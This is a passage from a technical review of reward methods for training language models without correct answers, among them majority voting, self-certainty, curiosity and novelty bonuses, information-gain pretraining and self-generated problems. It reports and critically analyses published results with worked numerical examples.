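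He and colleagues make use of the collapse by measuring how long a model can train by majority vote before its reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts for which the vote gives the same reward as the correct answer would. When it is close to zero, nearly all of the model's attempts give the same wrong answer.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test could help a developer choose which model to train, and it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven in full. It also predicted the gains better than the usual method, which samples many answers and checks whether any is right. In the fastest version of the test, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. This clearly separated weak candidates from strong ones, but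 seven models are too few to show how well the test ranks similar ones.

Larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B became unstable well before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, Meta's open model family, collapsed about 40 steps earlier than the 3-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the votes. The largest model in the comparison had only 8 billion parameters, but if the pattern holds at greater sizes, it would be a serious obstacle to using these rewards in frontier models.

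Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a base model and an instruction-tuned one in different proportions, and found that mixtures with higher initial entropy generally gained more from training on self-certainty. He and colleagues found that base models had higher entropy but collapsed faster than fine-tuned ones. These findings seem to conflict over which models benefit, but both can be true because a base model has more to gain from better formatting, while a fine-tuned model may more often give the highest probability to a correct answer, so sharpening does less harm.

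Even a good starting model can collapse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 80% when He and colleagues trained it by majority vote on mathematics. Jin and colleagues trained the same model with certainty rewards on code, and it collapsed within about 100 steps.

He and colleagues expect a model's judgements of its own answers to work better as a reward on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then judged in response to a separate prompt whether it was valid, and this judgement served as the reward. At around step 200, the model began to exploit errors in its own checking, but the reward became more accurate again and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just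 over 60% to more than 80%. The base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts they tried, so this method also depends on what the model can already do.

### FREIA and the free-energy label

FREIA is a method meant to keep a model from settling too early on a wrong answer. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* describes FREIA's reward as a form of expected free energy that combines consensus with exploration.

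FREIA first samples eight answers and gives each distinct answer a weight w, proportional to the square of its frequency. It then calculates the group's confidence,

C = 1 − H(w) / ln M

where M is the number of distinct answers. C is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they are evenly divided. The reward for an answer is

R = C × (1 if it is the majority answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − C) × tanh(−ln w)

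The tanh function keeps the exploration term between 0 and 1, and the term is larger for rarer answers. The table shows the rewards when the model produces two distinct answers.

| Split of the eight answers | Confidence C | Reward for the majority answer | Reward for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

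FREIA therefore discourages a weak majority and reinforces a strong one. In the paper's example of a 5-to-3 split, the minority is right, but the rewards would be the same if it were wrong. The rule can also reward noise. If three answers agree and the other five all differ, each of the five earns 0.68 and each of the three earns 0.60.

Another adjustment reduces the influence of unusually high or low rewards. In the 7-to-1 case, it changes the advantage of the one answer that differs from −2.65 to −0.25, so training barely discourages that answer.

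The researchers trained three small models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | TTRL | Intuitor | FREIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 33.2 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.6 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 42.4 | 45.9 |

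FREIA matched or slightly beat training with correct answers on all three. But TTRL came within 0.6 points of FREIA each time, and one more correct answer on either of the two 30-problem AIME tests would raise the average by 0.56 points. The comparison is more informative about majority voting than about free energy. If voting works almost as well as correct answers, training with correct answers probably also did little more in these runs than concentrate probability on answers the models already favoured.

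The researchers also removed parts of FREIA to see what each contributed. On the first model, the average fell to 36.3 without the exploration term and to 37.3 without the adjustment to the advantages. Both are below TTRL's 38.1, so neither part alone improved on plain majority voting. The exploration term appeared to keep the model's solutions more varied. GPT-4o rated their diversity 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.23 for TTRL and 1.05 for GRPO.

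FREIA takes little from active inference except the division of G into preferences and information. It replaces the preference distribution with the majority answer, so the preferred answer is whichever one the model already gives most often. It replaces information gain with the surprise of an answer, which is a prediction-error reward and, like other such rewards, is vulnerable to noise. The paper proves that its reward is equivalent to a weighted form of G, but only by assuming that these replacements are valid.

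The larger difference from active inference is that FREIA uses the model's own answers as its observations, so nothing from outside the model can correct an error those answers share. As training increases agreement, C approaches 1 and the reward turns into a majority vote. FREIA can therefore avoid reinforcing a wrong answer while the model's attempts still disagree, but once seven of eight attempts give that answer, FREIA reinforces it as TTRL would.

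## Curiosity and information-gain rewards in language-model training

FREIA is meant to keep a model from settling on one answer too early when it trains without correct answers. The same problem occurs in training with correct answers. A model's attempts at a question grow more alike as training continues, and once they all succeed or all fail, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Several research groups have therefore added a curiosity bonus to the task reward. Others reward a model for reasoning that helps it predict ordinary text, which removes the need for a separate task.

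### A bonus for improbable answers

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) began with the oldest curiosity reward, a bonus that shrinks with each visit to the same state. They converted the model's internal representation of each answer into a short code and counted how often each code occurred. Most answers had the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

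Their own method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), instead uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer o of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T) × Σ ln π(oₜ | question, earlier tokens)

This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. It is also one of the certainty rewards, the average log probability, with its sign reversed. The total reward is

r̃ = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

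where r is the task reward, ω is a weight that falls during training, α scales the bonus, and κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. The table shows the result when ω is 1, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

| Answer | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and predictable | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Correct and improbable | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and improbable | 0.5 | −0.67 |
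| Wrong and predictable | 0.1 | −0.90 |

The bonus favours unusual correct answers and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The cap ensures that no wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

However, the bonus can still have a large influence despite the cap, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If a group consisted of only the two wrong answers in the table, their advantages would be 1 and −1. So when every attempt fails, the bonus alone determines what the model learns, and training reinforces the less predictable failures.

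CDE has another bonus for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a critic to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. CDE gives the critic several output heads and adds half the standard deviation of their predictions to the token's ordinary advantage. This bonus is capped at a third of that advantage's size. If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the bonus is 0.11, which raises an advantage of 0.6 to 0.71.

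This resembles the ensemble disagreement in Plan2Explore, but Plan2Explore's models predict what the agent will see, whereas CDE's heads predict the task reward and so can't be trained without it.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on the DAPO-17k mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Training | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
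|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

The AIME gains range from 2.5 to 4 points, or roughly one extra problem out of 30. Two heads barely helped, with an average of 46.6%. Even with 16 heads, PPO did only slightly better than GRPO without a bonus.

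The perplexity bonus improved the average only when its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. Gradual reductions in the weight gave 48.7% and 49.7%. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly, giving 50.6%.

The disagreement bonus worked at a constant weight, probably because it shrinks by itself. Disagreement among the heads fell as training continued, and it was higher on unfamiliar questions than on the training questions. A perplexity bonus need not shrink, since a model can keep its output surprising by making it more random, a version of the noisy-television problem in which the model produces the noise.

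### Novelty as a reward for wrong answers

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses random network distillation. Its method, IMAGINE, measures the novelty of a question and its answer by the predictor network's error on them.

IMAGINE scores the novelty of each complete answer once, because scoring it after every token would bias the model towards long answers. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens, for example, contain 2,434 partial answers, most of them short. The predictor would therefore be trained on little long text and would keep scoring it as novel. Only wrong answers receive the novelty bonus, which ranges from 0 for the least novel in a batch to 0.5 for the most novel and shrinks as training proceeds.

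IMAGINE also adds the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so it never lowers the advantage of a correct answer. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds. Its advantage is 2, and each failure has an advantage of −0.5, which the maximum bonus raises to 0. If all five attempts fail in the same way, their ordinary advantages are 0 and the bonus is the only training signal.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and on two versions of the number puzzle Countdown, and averaged the results of five runs.

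| Test | PPO | PPO with IMAGINE | GRPO | GRPO with IMAGINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.5% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | 55.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Countdown, four numbers | 33.1% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 47.4% |

The gains were largest on the hardest task, where the ordinary reward is most often zero. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems solved rose from 30% to 36.7%, or from 9 problems to 11. The paper's headline figure of 22% is the relative increase. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also improved, though by only about one point on GSM8K.

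Gao and colleagues added the parts of IMAGINE one at a time on the easier version of Countdown. Scoring whole answers raised GRPO's accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers raised it to 70.7%, and adding the bonus after the advantage calculation raised it to 71.3%. The last two gains are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about two points. On the harder version, training didn't converge when the bonus faded too slowly, and exploration ended early when it faded too quickly.

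On Countdown, IMAGINE lengthened training by 3% to 5% with PPO and by 11% to 20% with GRPO, perhaps partly because the answers became longer. The novelty networks are tiny, with layers of 16, 8 and 1 units. They probably respond more to an answer's surface features than to its argument, so an answer can score high on novelty without using a new solution method.

### Variety in open-ended answers

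Reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to make a model's answers to the same request more alike. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity reward to restore some of the variety. A forward model predicts how the next token will change the language model's internal representation of the text, and the curiosity reward is the prediction error. A token receives this reward only if it was not the language model's most probable choice, which was true of about 20% of tokens. The total reward still includes the reward model's score and the usual KL penalty.

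The researchers trained four models to summarise Reddit posts. They measured variety as the share of distinct word sequences across ten answers to the same request.

| Model | Variety after fine-tuning | After ordinary RLHF | With curiosity | Reward-model score, ordinary RLHF | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
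| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

Training with curiosity restored between 8% and 51% of the variety that ordinary training had removed, without lowering the reward-model score. That score comes from the reward model used in training, so it may miss flaws that the language model learned to exploit. On MT-Bench, a more independent check in which GPT-4 grades answers to conversational questions, all four models trained with curiosity on general instructions scored 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10 higher than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

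Giving the bonus to every token lowered Gemma-2B's reward-model score from 0.95 to 0.88 and left variety about the same. Sun and colleagues also had to give curiosity a small weight because its raw values were much larger than the task reward's.

### What curiosity would do without a task

The main experiments in all three papers keep the task reward, so they do not directly show what curiosity alone would do to a language model. In CDE, removing the task reward would also remove the perplexity bonus, because the cap on the bonus would be zero.

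Without the cap, the average perplexity bonus is highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random text would receive 11.9 nats per token, far more than any readable answer. Dai and colleagues introduced the cap partly because they expected an unconstrained bonus to encourage improbable but poor answers. A reward based on random network distillation would probably also favour gibberish, at least until the predictor learned to match the random network's output for such text.

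Curiosity alone worked better in Atari games because losing returned the agent to a familiar opening screen. A language model that writes nonsense about a mathematics problem faces no such consequence unless a checker or environment provides one.

### Predicting text after thinking

Ordinary text provides a large supply of tasks, since every word is something to predict. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task. The model reads the start of a text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts what comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches the next token or tokens, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the text reads "The kettle is on the stove", predicting "stove" after "the" earns 1, while predicting "hob" earns 0 even though it is a sensible guess.

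The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason, and used the 4,428 competition problems and solutions in OmniMATH. They first used a smaller model to remove the positions that were easy to predict. At each remaining position, the 14B model made eight attempts at the prediction, which the researchers compared using GRPO.

| Method | Easy tokens | Medium | Hard |
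|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, prediction after reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The trained model predicted tokens about as accurately as a 32-billion-parameter version of the starting model. Its accuracy rose smoothly between 100 and 1,200 training steps, which is only a twelvefold range of compute. It scored 71.1% on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, up from 68.9%.

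Dong and colleagues then trained the models with verifiable rewards on 256 problems. The original model improved from 51.2% to 52.7%, and the one already trained on text improved from 56.3% to 58.3%, so most of the latter's advantage existed before this stage. A model that had continued ordinary next-token training on the same text improved from only 10.7% to 13.0%. This is a weak comparison, because training a reasoning model directly on written solutions seems to have disrupted its tendency to reason.

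### RLP and its information-gain reward

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a measure of how much a thought improves a prediction. For a thought c before token xₜ, the reward is

r(c) = ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens, c) − ln p̄(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the current model's probability after the thought. The baseline p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated average of the model's weights, without the thought. The average reward is the reduction in next-token loss relative to this baseline.

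In the kettle example, the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.125 without writing a thought first. Suppose it now writes four different thoughts. RLP calculates each thought's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that thought's reward and multiplying the difference by 4/3, a small statistical correction for a group of four.

| Probability of "stove" after the thought | Reward | Advantage |
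|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.462 |
| 0.125 | 0 | −0.462 |
| 0.0625 | −0.693 | −1.386 |

Training makes the first two thoughts more likely and the others less likely. It changes the model only through the probabilities of the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token loss.

The baseline cancels out of these advantages because it is the same for every thought in the group. If the model had given "stove" a probability of 0.8 without thinking, all four rewards would be negative, but the advantages would be unchanged. RLP can therefore reinforce a thought that makes the prediction worse if the other thoughts make it even worse. This contradicts the paper's claim that RLP rewards only thoughts that help.

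The "information gain" in RLP also differs from the kind in expected free energy because a thought contains no new observation. The model produces it from text it has already read, so a predictor that already made perfect use of that text could not gain anything on average by thinking. RLP rewards extra computation that helps the model predict better from the same text.

RLP is still closely related to variational free energy. Suppose the thought c is a hidden variable and the model's belief about it equals its prior. The complexity term is then zero, and free energy is the average of −ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens, c) over thoughts. RLP lowers this average by making thoughts that help predict xₜ more likely.

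Hatamizadeh and colleagues used mathematics and science tests to compare RLP with further next-token training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model received 1 billion more tokens under each method. The 12-billion-parameter model received either 250 million tokens of RLP or 200 billion tokens of next-token training. Both versions of each model then went through the same fine-tuning and training with verifiable rewards.

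| Model | Next-token training | RLP | Next-token training, after later stages | RLP, after later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.9% | 36.0% | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The paper says that RLP's gains compound with later training, but its lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 for the smaller model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the larger one. Much of the early advantage probably came from the habit of reasoning before answering, which the later stages teach anyway. The averages also count science, where RLP helped most, twice, once for the most probable answer and once for sampled answers. Before the later stages, the smaller model scored 31.7% in mathematics with RLP and 30.8% with next-token training.

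RLP uses more compute per token than next-token training, but it also did better when total compute was equal. In a separate test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 170 million tokens of RLP used as much compute as 6 billion tokens of next-token training. RLP's average score was 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for next-token training. With the same compute, RLP also beat Reinforcement Pre-Training, by 42.9% to 35.7%.

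The thoughts had to be long for RLP to help. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model's average score was 11.5%, well below its 34.2% before RLP. A limit of 2,048 tokens gave 42.2%, and doubling the limit brought almost no further gain.

### How close this comes to pretraining

RLP is the closest of these objectives to a pretraining loss. It can use unlabelled text, whereas CDE and IMAGINE need problems with known answers. It can in principle assign a reward at every token, and its average reward measures the same thing as the pretraining loss. RLP is a primary objective in its own training stage because it supplies the whole learning signal.

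RLP has no separate checker, but the text still supplies the answer, because the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A confident wrong prediction therefore lowers the reward, whereas a model rewarded for its own certainty can earn more by consistently giving the same wrong answer. The model can't influence what it observes under RLP, since the text fixes the next token, so it gets no practice in seeking evidence.

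Compute is the main obstacle to using RLP for all of pretraining. In these experiments, the model received a reward for only one randomly chosen token per document. With the preferred settings, it writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens, to learn from that one token. Doing this for every token in the main stage of K2-Horizon's pretraining could require generating about 500 quadrillion tokens.

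Both methods also start from a pretrained model, since an untrained network would generate random tokens as its thoughts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) studies how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can begin, using mathematics problems instead of text prediction. Reinforcement learning improved a 1-billion-parameter model even at early checkpoints, but on the harder MATH problems the model never caught up with versions that had supervised fine-tuning first. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap, which suggests that the pretraining data was the main limit.

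The largest models in the two original papers have 14 billion parameters. RLP raised the average score of one of them, Qwen3-14B-Base, from 60.7% to 65.0% after 1 billion tokens. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends reinforcement pre-training to looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times.

### Whether language models already behave curiously

A language model may show curiosity without any of these rewards, because it learns from text written by curious people. *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a psychological questionnaire on curiosity and then tested models' behaviour. In one game, a model guessed a word with missing letters and could ask to see the answer. In another, it chose between two submarine windows, one with a known fish outside and one with an unknown fish. The researchers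 also counted the questions each model asked in a conversation with a stranger, played by another language model.

The models generally sought information readily but were cautious about uncertainty. On the questionnaire's seven-point scale, GPT-4o's self-rating for enjoyment of exploration was 6.6, compared with 5.0 for people. Every model's self-rating for thrill-seeking was below the human average of 4.9, and Gemini's was the lowest at 1.6. The models showed a similar pattern in the submarine game.

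Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable trait of curiosity. Many of them answered related questions less consistently than people do, and instructions to act as a curious student or a person without emotions changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores substantially. The researchers attribute the pattern to human text and safety training. The word game is also weak evidence of a desire to learn, because the models gave up nothing to see the answer.

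Researchers trained models to reason by asking themselves questions such as "What if" and "Why", using examples written by GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Qwen2.5-7B's score on DetectBench, a test of finding clues in long passages, rose from 40.3% to 64.0%, compared with 54.5% after training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The self-questioning answers averaged 633 tokens against 511, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The training didn't reward curiosity, so a model that asks itself many questions may simply be imitating examples.

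## Curiosity as a way to choose what a model trains on

A curiosity reward can train a separate explorer that gathers experience, while the model that developers want to improve learns from that experience by ordinary prediction or from checked answers. In Plan2Explore, for example, the exploration policy sought disagreement among predictions, and the world model was trained only to predict.

The process is a loop:

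1. The explorer acts in an environment or writes a problem.
2. The system records the result, such as the next image or the output of a program.
3. The model trains on the record with its usual loss or reward.
4. The system measures where the model now does badly, which changes what earns the explorer a reward.
5. The explorer sets out again.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) block the intrinsic reward's gradients from reaching the world model, so the reward can affect that model only through the data the explorer collects. Curiosity is therefore the explorer's primary objective, while the world model's is still prediction.

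Even so, the explorer can greatly change what the model trains on. Suppose sharp turns make up 0.1% of the recordings of people playing a game, and 20% of the recordings from an explorer that looks for errors. If half of the training data comes from each source, sharp turns make up about 10% of it, about 100 times their share in the recordings of people.

The arrangement also avoids the gibberish that a direct reward for improbable text could encourage, because the model still does best by predicting well. But the explorer can still collect useless training data, for example by recording a noisy television.

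### Problems that a model sets itself

For language models, the explorer can be a model that writes problems. R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, alternates between training a challenger that proposes questions and a solver that answers them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the challenger's reward as

r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the probability that the solver gives its most common answer. The reward is highest when p is one half.

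Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single language model as both proposer and solver. If a share s of the solver's attempts are correct, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The table compares the rules for a problem with eight attempts.

| Number of attempts | R-Zero reward if this many give the most common answer | Absolute Zero reward if this many are correct |
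|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver gets right only once, although they write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. Neither rule rewards a problem that the solver gets right on every attempt, and under GRPO the solver would learn nothing from such a problem.

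More importantly, R-Zero and Absolute Zero get the right answer from different sources. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Absolute Zero runs programs in Python to establish the right answer and to check the solver's. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the input 3 and the output 7. The solver is given part of this and has to work out the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program itself.

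Suppose the right answer is 7, but five of the solver's eight attempts give 8 and three give 7. R-Zero, which treats the majority answer as correct, gives the challenger a reward of 0.75 and trains the solver towards 8. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 0.625 and rewards the three attempts that give 7. Training on the majority vote can entrench the mistake over further rounds, as happened when models trained on their own certainty collapsed.

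A vote also cannot identify questions that have no answer. If the challenger asks how a future coin toss will land, the solver's attempts may split evenly, which gives the challenger the full reward however often it asks. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* raises a related objection for models that learn to use image tools. The reward measures how confused the solver is, but a confusing problem may not need a tool.

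*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding the problem-writer for disagreement among several solvers, much as Plan2Explore rewarded disagreement among several predictors. This may select better problems, but it does not supply their answers.

Running code ensures that the answers are correct, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing what to train on. The proposer's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds now, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the model can learn from a problem. If the solver can only guess a program's output, and guesses right one time in eight, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875 even if practice never improves the solver's guesses.

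Absolute Zero still raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model by 10.9 points, and that of the code-specialised version by 15.2 points, although all the training problems were about code. Code models trained with verifiable rewards on problems from people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Across coding and mathematics together, Absolute Zero beat the best earlier models of its kind by 1.8 points, although some of those had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

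The gains also grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a code model with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Under certainty rewards, larger models had collapsed sooner, so this is some evidence that an outside checker makes self-directed training easier to scale. But it comes from three fairly small models, and "zero data" describes only this stage of training, because all three had first learned from human text and code.

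### PROWL-1 and the search for a world model's mistakes

A world model for a video game takes recent images and a player's actions and generates the images that should follow. Developers usually train such models on recordings of people, who mostly do ordinary things successfully, so the training data contains few unusual moves. *Introducing PROWL-1* (Hawke, 2026) describes how Odyssey, a company that develops world models, addresses this problem. An agent plays Minecraft and earns rewards for finding situations that the world model predicts badly.

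Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, explain the method in detail. They started with an openly available video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on recordings of people looking for caves. The explorer was an existing model that could already play Minecraft. After each stretch of play, the world model received the opening images and the explorer's actions, and generated its own version of what followed. The researchers compared this with the real game and gave the explorer the score

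score = z(image error) + λ × z(motion error) + change in image error

The function z gives the number of standard deviations by which an error exceeds the average error across the stored recordings. Image error is the difference between the predicted and real images after a network compresses them. Motion error is the difference between the predicted and real movement on the screen, which matters because a model can generate a convincing scene that doesn't respond to the player's commands. The weight λ sets how much motion error counts.

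With λ at 0.1, a recording scores 2.1 if its image error is 2 standard deviations above average and its motion error is 1 above. If training lowers its raw image error by 0.3, the last term becomes −0.3, and the z terms usually fall too. The system keeps recordings in a buffer and rescores them after each update, so training shifts away from failures that the model has corrected.

The last term makes the score nearly the opposite of a learning-progress reward, which increases when the model improves. A recording that never gets easier to predict keeps its priority, even if it is hard only because its content is random. The score alone therefore does not solve the noisy-television problem.

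Güzel and colleagues deal with a different source of useless errors by penalising the explorer for drifting from its original way of playing. The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. With a weight of 0.5, the explorer learned to jerk the camera around, eventually about twice as fast as explorers with stronger penalties. The world model could have learned to predict these movements, but it would have learned less about more useful situations. Weights of 1.0 and 1.5 prevented the jerking.

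The world model kept its usual training objective throughout. In this stage, half of its data came from the buffer and half from the human recordings, and the researchers updated only the roughly 280 million parameters that handle the player's actions.

To isolate the effect of the search, Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the world model the same amount of further training on recordings from the original player, which did not learn to look for failures. PROWL did better than this copy on three Minecraft tasks absent from training, on failures found by other explorers, on new combinations of actions, and on longer predictions of up to 10.8 seconds. In one of Hawke's examples, the explorer found a 180-degree turn followed by a dash, a move absent from the recordings of human play. The improved model rendered it, while the model trained only on those recordings broke down halfway through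 the turn.

This is good evidence that searching for errors collects better data than ordinary play, but the advantage depended on tuning. The researchers used one setting for the unfamiliar tasks and action combinations and another, with a stronger penalty, for the failures found by other explorers, so no single setting accounts for all the results.

*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) describes an earlier agent that looked for situations where a world model's predictions were uncertain, as measured by their entropy. Fine-tuning on the resulting data improved image accuracy by up to 7.4 decibels, or about 5.5 times less squared error. Measuring entropy doesn't require a comparison with the real game, but it misses cases where the world model is confidently wrong, which PROWL catches by making that comparison directly.

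In Odyssey's *Our Path to Superintelligence*, Cameron (2026) argues that agents and world models can keep pushing each other into harder situations, producing experience that "does not run dry". He also wants agents to learn inside generated worlds instead of hand-built games. But PROWL found the world model's errors by comparing it with real Minecraft. An agent trained only inside the world model would have no such check, and could learn to rely on the model's errors. Hawke suggests using physics simulators and real robots, which would keep an outside check, but progress would then depend on how much can be learned from them.

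### Which rewards collect useful experience

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards using the world-model agent DreamerV3 and two variants of it. They sorted the rewards into curiosity (based on predictions), entropy (based on how widely the agent ranges) and competency (based on how reliably the agent can bring about different outcomes). After each agent had explored, the researchers trained policies for particular tasks inside its world model, as in the Plan2Explore experiments.

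Curiosity rewards did best overall. On 25 simulated-body tasks, many agents matched one trained on the task reward from the start. Craftax, a faster version of the game Crafter, was much harder, and the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did well there, but many entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration, so visiting many different states was evidently not enough to build a useful model.

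A reward called Never Give Up did best across the image-based tasks that require combining skills. It multiplies two kinds of novelty, one measured within the current episode and one over the agent's whole life. The agent therefore stops getting a reward for visiting a rare place once it has looked around, but can get one again in a later episode.

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, applied the loop to a language model without changing its weights. Their system explores a text game in which, for example, pouring water on a carrot seed produces a grown carrot. It has three parts:

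- The Statistician is a language model that predicts the result of an action, given a list of hypotheses about the game in its prompt.
- The Scientist is a language model that reads recent results and proposes better hypotheses.
- The Experimenter is a small network that learns to take actions whose results would test the hypotheses.

The system accepts a new hypothesis if it makes the recorded results more probable. If the hypothesis lowers the total log probability by d, the system accepts it with probability e^(−d), so a drop of 1 gives a 37% chance. This helps the search escape from hypotheses that are good but not the best.

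Levy and colleagues tried several rewards for the Experimenter. One was surprise, −ln p of the result. Another was the absolute change in ln p when the hypotheses changed, a form of learning progress that also rewards forgetting. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved predictions during training, where 0 means no improvement and higher is better.

| How the Experimenter chose actions | Moving onto an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
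|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress within six hand-defined types of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Surprise | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Scripted to match the test | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Choosing actions by surprise clearly beat choosing them at random on the rare events, while choosing them by learning progress did worse than random. The game has simple rules and probably little noise, so an agent seeking surprise had few distractions. The result fits Keller and colleagues' finding that plain prediction error can be enough, but it is weak evidence about messier environments.

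The comparison also favors the trained Experimenters. They took 3,600 actions in each round to learn from, while the random and scripted ones took 150, although only the last 150 results from the trained ones went to the Scientist. Exploration in this case avoided retraining a language model but took 24 times as many actions.

The company Induction Labs makes a more ambitious claim. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Li's method, "intrinsic discovery", produced up to five times more diverse states. The company used it to train a world model of a computer terminal without human-supervised data in that stage. The resulting model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it had not trained on.

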